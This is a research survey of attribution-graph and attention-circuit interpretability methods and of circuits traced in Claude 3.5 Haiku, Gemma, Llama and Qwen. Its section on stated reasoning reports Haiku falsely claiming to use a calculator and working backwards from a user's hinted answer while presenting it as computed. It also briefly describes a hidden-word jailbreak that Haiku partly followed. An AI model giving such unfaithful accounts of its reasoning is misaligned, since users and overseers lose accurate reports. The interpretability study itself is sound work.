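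Luger and colleagues studied a head that selects answers in Haiku, and their results make that possibility more plausible. The text that activated the head most strongly included no multiple-choice questions. The head also helped with sentiment classification and dialogue, using different features each time. In general, it seemed to match a query feature for being about to produce relevant content with content that the model had marked as relevant. They think this may be a single behaviour, but they examined only a few examples and don't have a precise enough description to test.

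### Computations spread over several heads

QK attributions explain one head at a time, which can be misleading if several heads share a computation. Suppose a model needs to copy a feature from position A but not from position B. Head 1 gives each position an attention weight of 0.5 and writes the feature with a positive sign. Head 2 gives B a weight of 0.5, gives the rest to a position without the feature, and writes the feature with a negative sign. Together, the heads copy the feature only from A. A researcher who looked only at head 1 would wrongly think the model also copies from B and try to explain why.

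Researchers use the term attention superposition for attention features that are spread across several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for it in an 18-layer model. They used multi-token transcoders, whose features carry information between positions using a learned mix of the heads' attention patterns. When they tied each feature to a single head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features attended more often between seemingly unrelated tokens.

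Computations may also extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the value vectors of heads in two layers at once, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs. This evidence is indirect because it only shows that the joint description is more compact. According to Luger and colleagues, nobody has confirmed a case in a real language model where a behaviour is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several heads are studied together.

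The opposite problem, one head with several unrelated functions, is easier to demonstrate. Luger and colleagues found a head in Haiku that links line breaks, the parts of long words, and the two tokens of a year such as 1776 ("1" and "776"). When the text contained a year, the attributions paired a feature for "1" with one for the three digits after it, which suggests that the head links the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers varied the year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a limit that attributions from individual prompts had not revealed.

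A head's attention can also depend on an earlier head's output. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a". The largest QK attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambian feature at "a", which an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. On sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one was actually foreign, the later head attended from the country most strongly to the foreign city 98% of the time. It therefore seems to attend more strongly between places that don't belong together. To check this in the Zambian text, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

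### Replacement attention layers

If heads are the wrong units, a trained layer might supply better ones, as transcoders do for MLP blocks. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a layer called Lorsa to predict the output of an attention layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Lorsa has about 32,000 small heads per layer instead of the original 32. Only 128 are active at each token, and each head writes along a single direction. About 25% of the learned heads drew on several of the original heads.

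*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announces graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine Lorsa with transcoders. The graphs show Lorsa nodes beside the MLP features, along with the query and key features that contribute most to each Lorsa node's attention. One example is the question about Dallas.

Lorsa simplifies what a head writes more than the computation that determines where it reads. It performed worse when He and colleagues made the queries and keys smaller, so they kept them full-sized and had each group of 128 units share a QK circuit. Jermyn and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to reproduce attention patterns from simple pairs of features, each with one direction in the query and one in the key. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features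 didn't reduce the error. Luger and colleagues write that units with a single output direction split up behaviours such as copying, which might be easier to understand whole. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lorsa explained less of the variance in the middle layers than in the others.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) compared keys that match the query in one chosen respect with keys that don't, and extracted the directions that distinguish them. This method doesn't need a trained dictionary. They tested it in Llama 3.1 8B on prompts such as "the jam is in box Z", where heads find the box by the item's place in the order and by its identity. Order took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Exchanging both components between two boxes' keys moved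 most of the attention to the wrong box, while exchanging random directions had almost no effect. Part of the attention score remained unexplained, and the researcher has to know in advance which features to look for.

### Competition, position and errors

A QK attribution explains a score, but the softmax turns scores into attention by comparing all positions. If two positions have scores of 3 and 1, the first gets 88% of the attention. If the second score rises to 3, the first position's share falls to 50%, although its score and feature pairs are unchanged. A head can use this comparison to attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise, and a reader couldn't identify that rule from any single pair of positions. The attributions for the competing positions are available, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

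Anthropic's harmful-purpose experiment shows why the other positions matter. Suppressing the harm feature on the right option did not consistently restore the correct answer. Adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, presumably because that option then competed less strongly. Anthropic suggests that other harm features may account for the difference. It also found that SAE errors interacted with the refusal feature in ways it could not explain.

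*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) computes scores from the weights and applies a softmax to them across all features in a dictionary. This shows which features a head could favour, but not which positions compete for its attention on a given prompt.

Kamath and colleagues also left the effect of position on induction for later work. Many models use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so an attention score depends partly on the distance between two tokens. If a text mentions two aunts, the model may need this distance to choose the more recent one.

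Many tracing tools still omit the QK circuit. *ADAG* (2026) automatically labels and groups the neurons in a graph. It uses Arora and colleagues' method, so its graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt would have the same gap as the original attribution graph.

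## How are the claims of an attribution graph tested?

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. This model matches the original model on one prompt but may work differently, just as a tangent matches a curve at one point but may be far from it elsewhere. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, therefore treat graphs as hypotheses that researchers need to test by intervening on the original model.

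### Predictions from the "DAG" graph

In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the supernodes for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to the answer "DAG" through features for the word's first letter. The D and A paths also pass through shared features that promote "DA". If the original model works this way, suppressing each word should have the following effects:

| Suppressed word | Features that should fall | Features that should change little |
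|---|---|---|
| "Digital" | D, "DA", "DAG" | A, G |
| "Analytics" | A, "DA", "DAG" | D, G |
| "Group" | G, "DAG" | D, A, "DA" |

The last column matters as much as the second. If suppressing any word lowered every later feature, we would learn only that the model is easy to disrupt on this prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one supernode at a time by multiplying its features' activations by −1, and recorded the activation of each other supernode as a fraction of its original value. Suppressing each word lowered the features for its letter. The "DA" features fell when the researchers suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics". Suppressing the supernode for A or for "DA" had only a minor effect on the score for "DAG". The A supernode contains a single feature, compared with six for D, and acts on "DAG" mainly through "DA". Suppressing the A supernode by a factor of −5 did affect the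 score.

A graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" gave a clearer example of a predicted null effect. It has one path to "basketball" from "sport" and another from "Michael Jordan", so suppressing the supernode on one path should not affect the supernode on the other. When tested, suppressing either supernode had a large effect on the score for "basketball" and a much smaller effect on the other supernode.

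Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. With attention frozen, a direct edge between two features consists of fixed linear weights, so an experiment on the original model is almost bound to confirm it. The fall in the D features after suppressing "Digital" was therefore nearly certain. Ameisen and colleagues say that knock-on effects are the real test. Here, that means checking whether the fall in D leads to a fall in "DA" and "DAG".

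### Constrained patching

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) writes to many layers, so a researcher has to decide where to change it. Adding the change at every one of those layers as the model runs can count the feature's effect twice.

Suppose a feature writes 1 unit to the output of MLP block 2 and 0.5 to the output of block 3. In the original model, block 3 may produce its 0.5 only because it reads the 1 unit from block 2. If a researcher adds both amounts to the original model, block 3 also adds its own 0.5 in response to the change at block 2. The total is then 2 instead of 1.5, and the excess can grow over further layers.

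Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns and the output $y^\ell$ of each MLP block.
2. Choose a range of layers and a steering factor $M$. For a feature with activation $a_s$ and decoder vectors $d_s^\ell$, calculate a new output for each block in the range:

$$\tilde{y}^\ell = y^\ell + (M - 1)\, a_s\, d_s^\ell$$

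3. Hold the blocks in the range at these outputs, so that they can't respond to one another's changes.
4. Let the later blocks run normally, with the attention patterns still fixed, and record the later features and the logits.

In the example, block 3 can no longer respond to the change at block 2, so the total is 1.5.

The range also affects the result. A short range leaves out what the feature writes to later layers, while a long one freezes blocks whose responses the researcher wants to see. The "Analytics" features, for example, act mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing them to level off before the end of the range reached layer 13, and then to shrink. They also describe iterative patching, which recomputes the features inside the range so that they can respond. This captures more of the effect, but errors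 build up because the CLT repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations.

### Why multiply by −1?

A factor of 0 removes a feature's contribution. A factor of −1 reverses it, which is twice as large a change. If the activation is 4, a factor of 0 subtracts $4d$ and a factor of −1 subtracts $8d$.

Ameisen and colleagues used negative factors because setting features to zero often didn't change the model's predictions enough. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism, so removing them leaves the rest in place. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a model's assistant persona, gives a related reason for steering instead of ablating. A model can read the same information from several tokens, so removing it at one token may make little difference. Self-repair can also hide the effect of an ablation.

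When Ameisen and colleagues add a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often set its activation well above the typical level. They call their choice of factors somewhat ad hoc.

### How well do graphs predict interventions?

The acronym test covers one prompt and a few groups of features. For a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on a sample of 20 prompts and measured the change in the model's output with KL divergence. A feature's influence score, which adds up all its paths to the output, predicted this change best. The weight of its direct edge to the output was the second-best predictor, and its activation was the worst. The indirect paths in a graph therefore contain information about the original model.

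They then ablated each feature and compared the resulting changes in later features with its influence on them in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly. In this test, they always patched from the feature's own layer to two layers later, rather than choosing the best layer for each feature. Both quantities are absolute values, so the correlation doesn't show whether the graphs predicted the right direction. Some of the agreement probably comes from direct edges, which the experiment was almost bound to confirm.

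The most demanding check compared how activations in the local replacement model and the original model responded to the same change. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At a similarity of 0.8, the error would be $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ even if the replacement model's response had the ideal size, so most of the error at that layer seems to come from the response's direction rather than its size.

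The predicted direction gradually got worse over further layers, and the predicted size became badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation divisors cause much of the error in size. Larger CLTs did not help and were slightly less accurate on some measures. Graphs built from per-layer transcoders would probably have the same problem, since their cosine similarities were about the same.

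Ameisen and colleagues point out that this decline seems to conflict with the successful tests on single prompts. One likely reason is that those tests are much easier to pass. They check only whether a group of features rises or falls, whereas the cosine similarity compares the whole pattern of changes.

### Objections and the controls that would answer them

Ameisen and colleagues call their validation of individual graphs "very coarse". They intervened on whole supernodes, so the results don't show that each feature has the role its group suggests. For each supernode, they also tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect on the logit. This choice exaggerates the effect, because even an irrelevant group of features will affect the logit more in some ranges than in others. They held attention patterns fixed, so the tests can't detect any effect on attention. Scaling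 features by large factors can also produce activations that don't occur in normal use.

| Objection | Control |
|---|---|
| Any large change might have the same effect | Change random features, with the same number in each layer and changes of the same size |
| Suppression might lower everything | Predict which features or answers should not change |
| The researcher may have picked the best layer or factor | Fix both in advance, or give the random features the same search |
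| The explanation may fit only the prompts that produced it | Test it on held-out prompts |
| Frozen attention may hide part of the response | Let attention respond |
| The model may be outside its normal range | Compare the changed activations with ordinary ones |

### Labelled groups against random features

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, applied several of these controls to Gemma 2 2B. For each of the 50 US states, they made a graph for a question that named a city and asked for the capital of its state. They used fixed rules to group and label the features. They then tried to replace one state with another, as in the Texas and California example at the start of this report, by suppressing the first state's features and strengthening the second's. They did this for all 2,450 ordered pairs of states.

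Attention patterns could change in response to each swap. For comparison, Birardi and Paulo also changed random features from outside the labelled groups, using the same number in each layer as in the swap. They had refined the grouping rules on a few pilot graphs and fixed those rules before the experiment. To check that the method was not specific to state capitals, they used it on three other subjects: the creators of fictional characters, company founders, and painters' first names.

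These are the results with the same steering strengths for every swap:

| Subject | Old answer gone, labelled | Old answer gone, random | New answer given, labelled | New answer given, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

Random features almost never produced the new answer, but they removed the old answer in most cases, and in three of the subjects they did so more often than the labelled features. A fall in the score for "DAG" is therefore weak evidence on its own. Ameisen and colleagues used much milder factors, so random features might have had less effect in their experiment, but their acronym test did not include random features for comparison.

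Birardi and Paulo raised the success rate for state capitals from 31.4% to 72.8% by trying seven combinations of groups and searching for the best strength. For random features, a strength search and the best of three random sets gave a rate of 0.7%. This is odd, because random features reached 4.6% without a search, and choosing the best of several attempts should not lower the rate. The comparison at fixed strengths is therefore safer to rely on.

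In another control, Birardi and Paulo ignored the labels and changed the most influential features in each graph until their total influence matched that of the labelled features. Only 4.2% of the state swaps succeeded. They also tested swaps to Texas using 22 features that a person had sorted into groups. These swaps produced "Austin" for 38 of the 49 other states, but for none after they shuffled the group labels.

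The experiment tests whether the groups have the right labels, but it is a much weaker test of the edges between them. In the other three subjects, the best results came from changing the groups for the intermediate step and the answer. Strengthening features for "Austin" could produce "Austin" even if the model doesn't normally reach that answer through Texas.

### A test of knock-on effects

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tests the intermediate steps more directly. The researchers gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an" because the word after that is "accountant". The graphs contained features for "accountant" that activated features for saying "an".

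The researchers selected the features for the planned word with a fixed rule. They set these features to zero on every prompt where the model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by 5 on every prompt where it had chosen the wrong one. When the right article was "an", zeroing the features made "an" less likely and multiplying them made it more likely. When the right article was "a", both changes had almost no effect.

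This difference fits the graphs, in which more of the influence on correct "an" answers flowed through the planned-word features. But "a" is also the more common article, and the smallest models always chose it, so the null effect is not a very demanding prediction. Multiplying random features at the same token did not improve the model's answers. Zeroing random features occasionally harmed them, so suppression is again the weaker evidence.

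The researchers then repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, so the planned-word features could only affect the output directly. The effects were much smaller, and multiplying by 5 hurt as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must therefore have depended on other features responding, as the graphs predicted. This is strong evidence for the indirect effects, since the experiment could easily have shown that the direct effects were enough.

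### Where steering works, and how to measure success

The result of an intervention can look specific to one feature even when much of it would occur with any feature. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing features for a rhyme word had an effect only at the line break before the new line. In *Planning or Improvisation*, Jacopin (2026) tested this finding with similar interventions on four small open models, using features that promote rhyme words.

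In Gemma 2 2B, adding a feature for "around" raised the probability of "around" as the next word from about 5 in 100 million to 0.48, but only at the last token of the prompt. Jacopin also tried ten random features from the same layer. Each raised the probability of the token it most strongly promotes, at the same position. An effect at a single position is therefore weak evidence about a feature's role. The size of the effect is better evidence, since none of the random features raised its token's probability above 4 in a million. In one of the Qwen models, however, the chosen feature was only four times as effective as the best random one, and Jacopin does not count that as evidence of a specific effect.

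The measure of success can also mislead. In another experiment, Jacopin steered Gemma at a line break and let it write a whole line. Without steering, 21 of 720 lines ended in a word from the rhyme group of "around"; with steering, 38 did. But steering had also made "around" the first word of 703 lines, and some of them repeated it at the end or went on to a word that rhymed with it, so the increase does not by itself show that the model planned the new rhyme. When Jacopin counted only lines that did not contain "around", the number fell from 17 without steering to 0 with it. Jacopin had preregistered the first measure but not the recount.

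Both Jacopin and Birardi and Paulo added a feature's decoder vectors at every later layer, which can count its effect twice. Their effect sizes are therefore hard to compare with those from constrained patching. Their comparisons of real features with random ones are less affected, because they steered both in the same way.

### Keeping the model within its normal range

Some of Birardi and Paulo's swaps failed because the factor was too large. At their default factor of 20, swaps to Oklahoma often produced a meaningless token and then the wrong city, Tulsa. Reducing the factor to 5 gave the right answer in 37 of 42 such cases.

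*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked for this problem in Gemma 3. After steering, patching or adding noise, the activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, and their lengths differed by at most 10%. Both figures were within the normal variation between prompts. Moving activations by a similar amount at the next token did not have the same effect on the model's stated confidence. General disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the paper's main result.

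Random directions may be too weak a control for the general damage that steering can do. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that strongly suppressing features in a Llama model reduced the diversity of its text to about 0.3 of the normal level, while a random direction of the same size left it at 0.9. Steering with a feature can therefore do more general damage than steering with a random direction, even if the feature's label is wrong. Random features are a better comparison because they also come from a trained dictionary.

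### Choosing factors and prompts in advance

In Jacopin's tests, the best factor ranged from 1 to 25 across combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, so a researcher can't use one factor everywhere. But choosing the best factor on the test prompts inflates the result. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for example, tried factors from 1 to 30 for one circuit and from −30 to −1 for a competing circuit, and kept the values that worked best. The intervention then consistently corrected the model's errors, but the search makes it hard to tell how well it would work on other prompts.

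The usual remedy is to choose the factor on one set of prompts and test it on another. *ObserverBench* (2026) does this for attention heads. From 3,072 new prompts, the researchers selected 1,536 that met conditions they had set beforehand. They used separate prompts to find the heads, fit their predictions, confirm them and run the final test. In an earlier version, they had required the model to be 95% accurate, but it reached only 93%, so they stopped before looking at any intervention results. They recorded their plans privately, which is a weaker safeguard than registering them with an independent body.

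*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the non-transformer model Mamba-2, registered its set of interventions and main predictions in advance. It then repeated many of the interventions on text from a second dataset and found that one pattern involving line breaks was specific to the first.

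## What have traced circuits shown about how models work?

The best-known traced circuits come from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced several of the model's behaviours with attribution graphs and tested the results with constrained patching. They labelled and grouped the features before seeing any intervention results, so they could not adjust the groups to fit. Other researchers have since tried to reproduce some of the findings in smaller, open models.

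### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The main route in the graph has three steps:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capital cities ("say a capital").
3. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate features that promote "Austin".

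Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and left the "say a capital" features almost unchanged. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features almost unchanged. Without the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. Without "say a capital", it gave completions that were not capitals.

For a more specific test, Lindsey and colleagues traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and took the California features from that graph. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that are not US states also worked, though some needed a stronger intervention.

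The model therefore uses a representation of Texas on this prompt. But the graph also has positive edges that run directly from Dallas to "Austin", so a learned association contributes to the answer. The swap doesn't show how much it contributes, because strong California features could outweigh the association even if it still made "Austin" more likely.

Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the same question and traced MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. They found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely tokens. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those in Haiku's graph, although the model and the units are different. The match is less surprising because Arora and colleagues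 knew which groups to look for and left out the other 234 neurons. Some of the labels are also imprecise, and one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston.

Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, produced the capitals of other states. But Arora and colleagues selected a separate steering factor for each group, from a range of −4 to 4, so the result shows only that some factor changes the answer, not that a factor fixed in advance would. Birardi and Paulo's swaps between states in Gemma 2 2B are better evidence on this point, because Birardi and Paulo used the same strengths throughout and compared the results with random features.

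Arora and colleagues also tested a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions of this kind, using the same range of factors each time. In most cases, steering this neuron could change the model's top answer from the capital to the intermediate step, the state (for example, from "Austin" to "Texas").

The two-step route also appeared in Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model. Lindsey and colleagues describe its graph for "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" in the joint report that five organisations published in August 2025. Texas features activate features for saying "Austin", and the graph again includes shortcuts from Dallas. All three studies found the same intermediate step, and the two that used transcoders also found shortcuts. *ADAG* points out that the Haiku and Llama findings depended on people interpreting the graphs by hand.

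### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's answer to "calc: 36+59=". The graph splits the problem into parts that the model works on in parallel:

- **Last digit.** Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for adding such numbers, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5.
- **Rough size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
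- **Combination.** Together, "ends in 5" and "near 92" single out 95.

The feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 works like an entry in a lookup table. There is a mathematical reason for such an intermediate step. Before its threshold applies, a feature's value is a sum of contributions, so for inputs $x$ and $y$ it has the form

$$h(x, y) = p(x) + q(y) + b$$

It follows that

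$$h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)$$

Suppose a feature reads two numbers directly, adding a contribution from each, and is active when the total is above a threshold. If it is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two pairs use the same four contributions. The feature therefore can't respond only to sums of 5 unless it reads from earlier features that have already combined the numbers in some way.

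Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by multiplying groups of features by −1:

| Suppressed features | Haiku's output |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | 91 |
| Adding 6 and 9 | Spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | Spread over a wider range |

Suppressing the last-digit feature of either number weakened the rest of the last-digit path and left most of the rough-size path intact. Suppressing the rough-size feature of either number mainly weakened the rough-size path instead. This is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate.

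The intervention that produced 98 disrupted the last digit, but there is no simple rule for which digit replaced it. The output keeps the 9 from 95 and ends in 8, as if the model had added 9 to itself. If it had, then suppressing "ends in 9" should leave 6 + 6 and give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn that such numerology "must be taken with a grain of salt".

Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in citations of the journal *Polymer*. Its volume 36 appeared in 1995, a year that can be calculated by adding 36 to 1959. When they replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected. So the model uses the same feature in text that does not look like arithmetic. How the model determines that it needs to add is still unexplained.

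Arora and colleagues looked for similar structure in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit, they found at least one neuron whose attribution separated sums ending in that digit from other sums well, and for some digits almost perfectly. As a check, they searched for neurons that tracked the remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9, and found dedicated neurons only for 2 and 5, which both divide 10. Neurons for the tens digit were noisier and may track the approximate size of the sum. The neurons' automatic descriptions did not reflect these roles. For example, the description of the neuron that best identified sums ending in 1 was about the word "and" before lists.

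These neurons suggest that last-digit features are not just a product of transcoder training. The lookup table is more doubtful. In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence from Kantamneni and Tegmark that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for the same task don't recover this structure. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to transcoder training, which rewards sparse features without preserving geometry and so can "shatter" one smooth structure into many separate features. However, Ameisen and colleagues found important features that the trigonometric account doesn't describe, such as features for sums that start with particular digits.

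### When stated reasoning differs from the traced computation

After Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer. Its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the bare sum. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from human explanations in its training data, but learned to perform it through a separate process.

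Haiku gave that explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. In three other examples, Haiku wrote out its reasoning first. For the square root of 0.64, the graph matched the text, since the model computed the square root of 64 and used the result. The other two examples involved the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't compute directly. In one, it wrote that it was using a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, which suggests that Haiku guessed, but an incomplete graph can't rule out a computation that the transcoder missed.

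In the last example, the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, so the cosine had to be 0.8 for the user's answer to be right. The graph traced Haiku's 0.8 to this hint:

1. Features for "4" came from the user's suggested answer.
2. Features for "5" came from the multiplication that was still to come.
3. Together they activated features for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted "8" as the next digit.

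Haiku presented the result as the value of the cosine. Suppressing any of these groups of features weakened the features after it and made Haiku less likely to output 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues also changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning in the cosine problem consistently ended at the new suggestion, while in the square-root problem it reached the correct answer every time.

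Changing the hint is enough to show that the answer depends on it, and this requires no access to the model's internals. The graph also shows how the model used the hint, which was to work backwards from the target by division. It doesn't show why the model used the hint, because that depends on the model's attention patterns, and the graph treats those as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues also chose these prompts with a clear guess about what they would find. Searching for misleading reasoning in ordinary use would be harder.

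### Planning a rhyme

Haiku also worked backwards from a target when writing a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise the line and choose a rhyme only at the last word.

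A second graph, for the word "like", contained the same "rabbit" features. These features promoted features for comparisons, which helped set up the phrase "like a starving rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model rewrote the line to end naturally in "habit".

They also injected "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line that ended in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line no longer rhymes, but its earlier words lead sensibly to "green", so the injected feature affected more than the last word.

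Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked the right features for the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* distinguishes two kinds of planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it. Suppose a model already represents "Austin" when it reads "The capital of Texas" and then writes "is Austin". This could be forward planning, but it isn't evidence of backward planning, because "is" was the obvious next word anyway. In Haiku's couplet, the effect of "rabbit" on "like" is evidence of backward planning.

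The paper looked for both kinds of planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 985 first lines of couplets. The larger models rhymed more than half the time. Their circuits tracked when a line was about to end and which sound it needed, but the researchers found no backward planning, even in the largest model. Steering the models towards chosen words in prose produced some planning of both kinds, with more in larger models. Jacopin's experiments on Gemma 2 2B, described in the previous section, also did not clearly show the model writing a whole line towards a new rhyme. The difference from Haiku could come from size, training or the transcoders.

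The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues describes features that promote rhymes for "bent". Some promote only words ending in "-ent", but others promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" or even "-es". The model may combine several rough rules to find rhymes, or the transcoder may have split a single feature into pieces.

### Familiar names and the "can't answer" features

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says it can't find a record of such a person. Lindsey and colleagues traced this response to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in almost any conversation with the assistant activate this group directly, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the effect. A competing path promotes the names of sports, but it is too weak to determine the answer.

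For Michael Jordan, Haiku answers "Basketball". Features for Jordan activate features for known people and known answers, and these suppress the "can't answer" group. The interventions mostly fit this account:

| Question about | Intervention | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" | Names a sport seemingly at random, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes gives words such as "Hypothetical" |
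| Michael Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unknown name" | Does not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Strengthen "known answer" | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Suppress "known answer" strongly | Eventually declines |

The third row contradicts the simple version of the account, in which an unfamiliar name is enough to make the model decline. Most of the interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

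The last row offers an explanation for an error Haiku made without any intervention, when it credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a famous paper that other people wrote. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they suppressed the features that would have made the model decline to answer. If so, the model treated a familiar name as a sign that it could answer the question. It is unclear whether the mechanism involves any deeper check of the model's knowledge.

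### Why inhibition is missing from the graphs

Attribution graphs leave out inactive features, so they can't show the suppression in the Jordan case. Stronger suppression is more likely to be missing from the graph because it is more likely to make a feature inactive. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 3 from the features for conversations with the assistant and −5 from the features for known people. The total is −2, which is below the threshold, so the feature is inactive and the graph has no edge for the −5.

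Lindsey and colleagues found the mechanism by comparing the Batkin and Jordan prompts. The "can't answer" features were active on the Batkin prompt, so they appeared in its graph. The researchers could then calculate the inputs to those features on the Jordan prompt. Ameisen and colleagues expect many future analyses to need paired prompts like these. They also suggest looking for inactive features that would become active after a single ablation, which would not require a guess about the mechanism.

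A graph can fail to reveal a cause unless researchers have a good comparison graph. In one test, a user concealed the word "bomb" in the first letters of a phrase, and Haiku began to comply before it stopped itself. The graphs showed how it spelled out the word, but not why its refusal features stayed inactive after it had done so. Lindsey and colleagues guessed that the model had not yet connected the word with the request to make a bomb. When they strongly activated a "make a bomb" feature at that word, the model could refuse immediately. This supports their guess, which came from comparing graphs and not from any edge in the graph for that moment.

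### Replications on smaller models

Researchers can't easily check a graph of Haiku, because nobody has a complete account of the model to compare it with. So Goodfire chose a task that was already partly understood, the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", so the next number should be above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in 2023 that some neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

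In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and made a graph for this one prompt. They took the features with the strongest edges to the ten likeliest answers, then varied the starting year to see which answers each feature promoted. These are some of the features they examined:

| Feature | Starting years | Years it promotes |
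|---|---|---|
| Large numbers | Almost any | Mainly after 60 |
| Narrow comparison | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| Single case | 11 only | Around 11 |
| Small numbers | Below 27 | Low numbers, often the wrong answer |
| Opposites | Odd | Even numbers |

Some of these features clearly help with the task, and the researchers found them without the laborious experiments of the original study. But few compare the two years as the neurons do. The "large numbers" feature would promote 62 even when the starting year is 1790, and others work only for a narrow range of starting years. The "opposites" feature is also active before the second half of phrases such as "pros and cons", and its role in this task is unclear.

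Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt, and a graph for another year might contain different narrow features. Combining many prompts, as the original study did, might give a cleaner picture. The researchers also found that a feature's effect on the answer did not always match the texts that activated it most. For example, the "large numbers" feature was most active before the larger of several years, but its effect in this task hardly depended on the starting year. The analysis measured how features contribute to the logits and did not test them by intervention.

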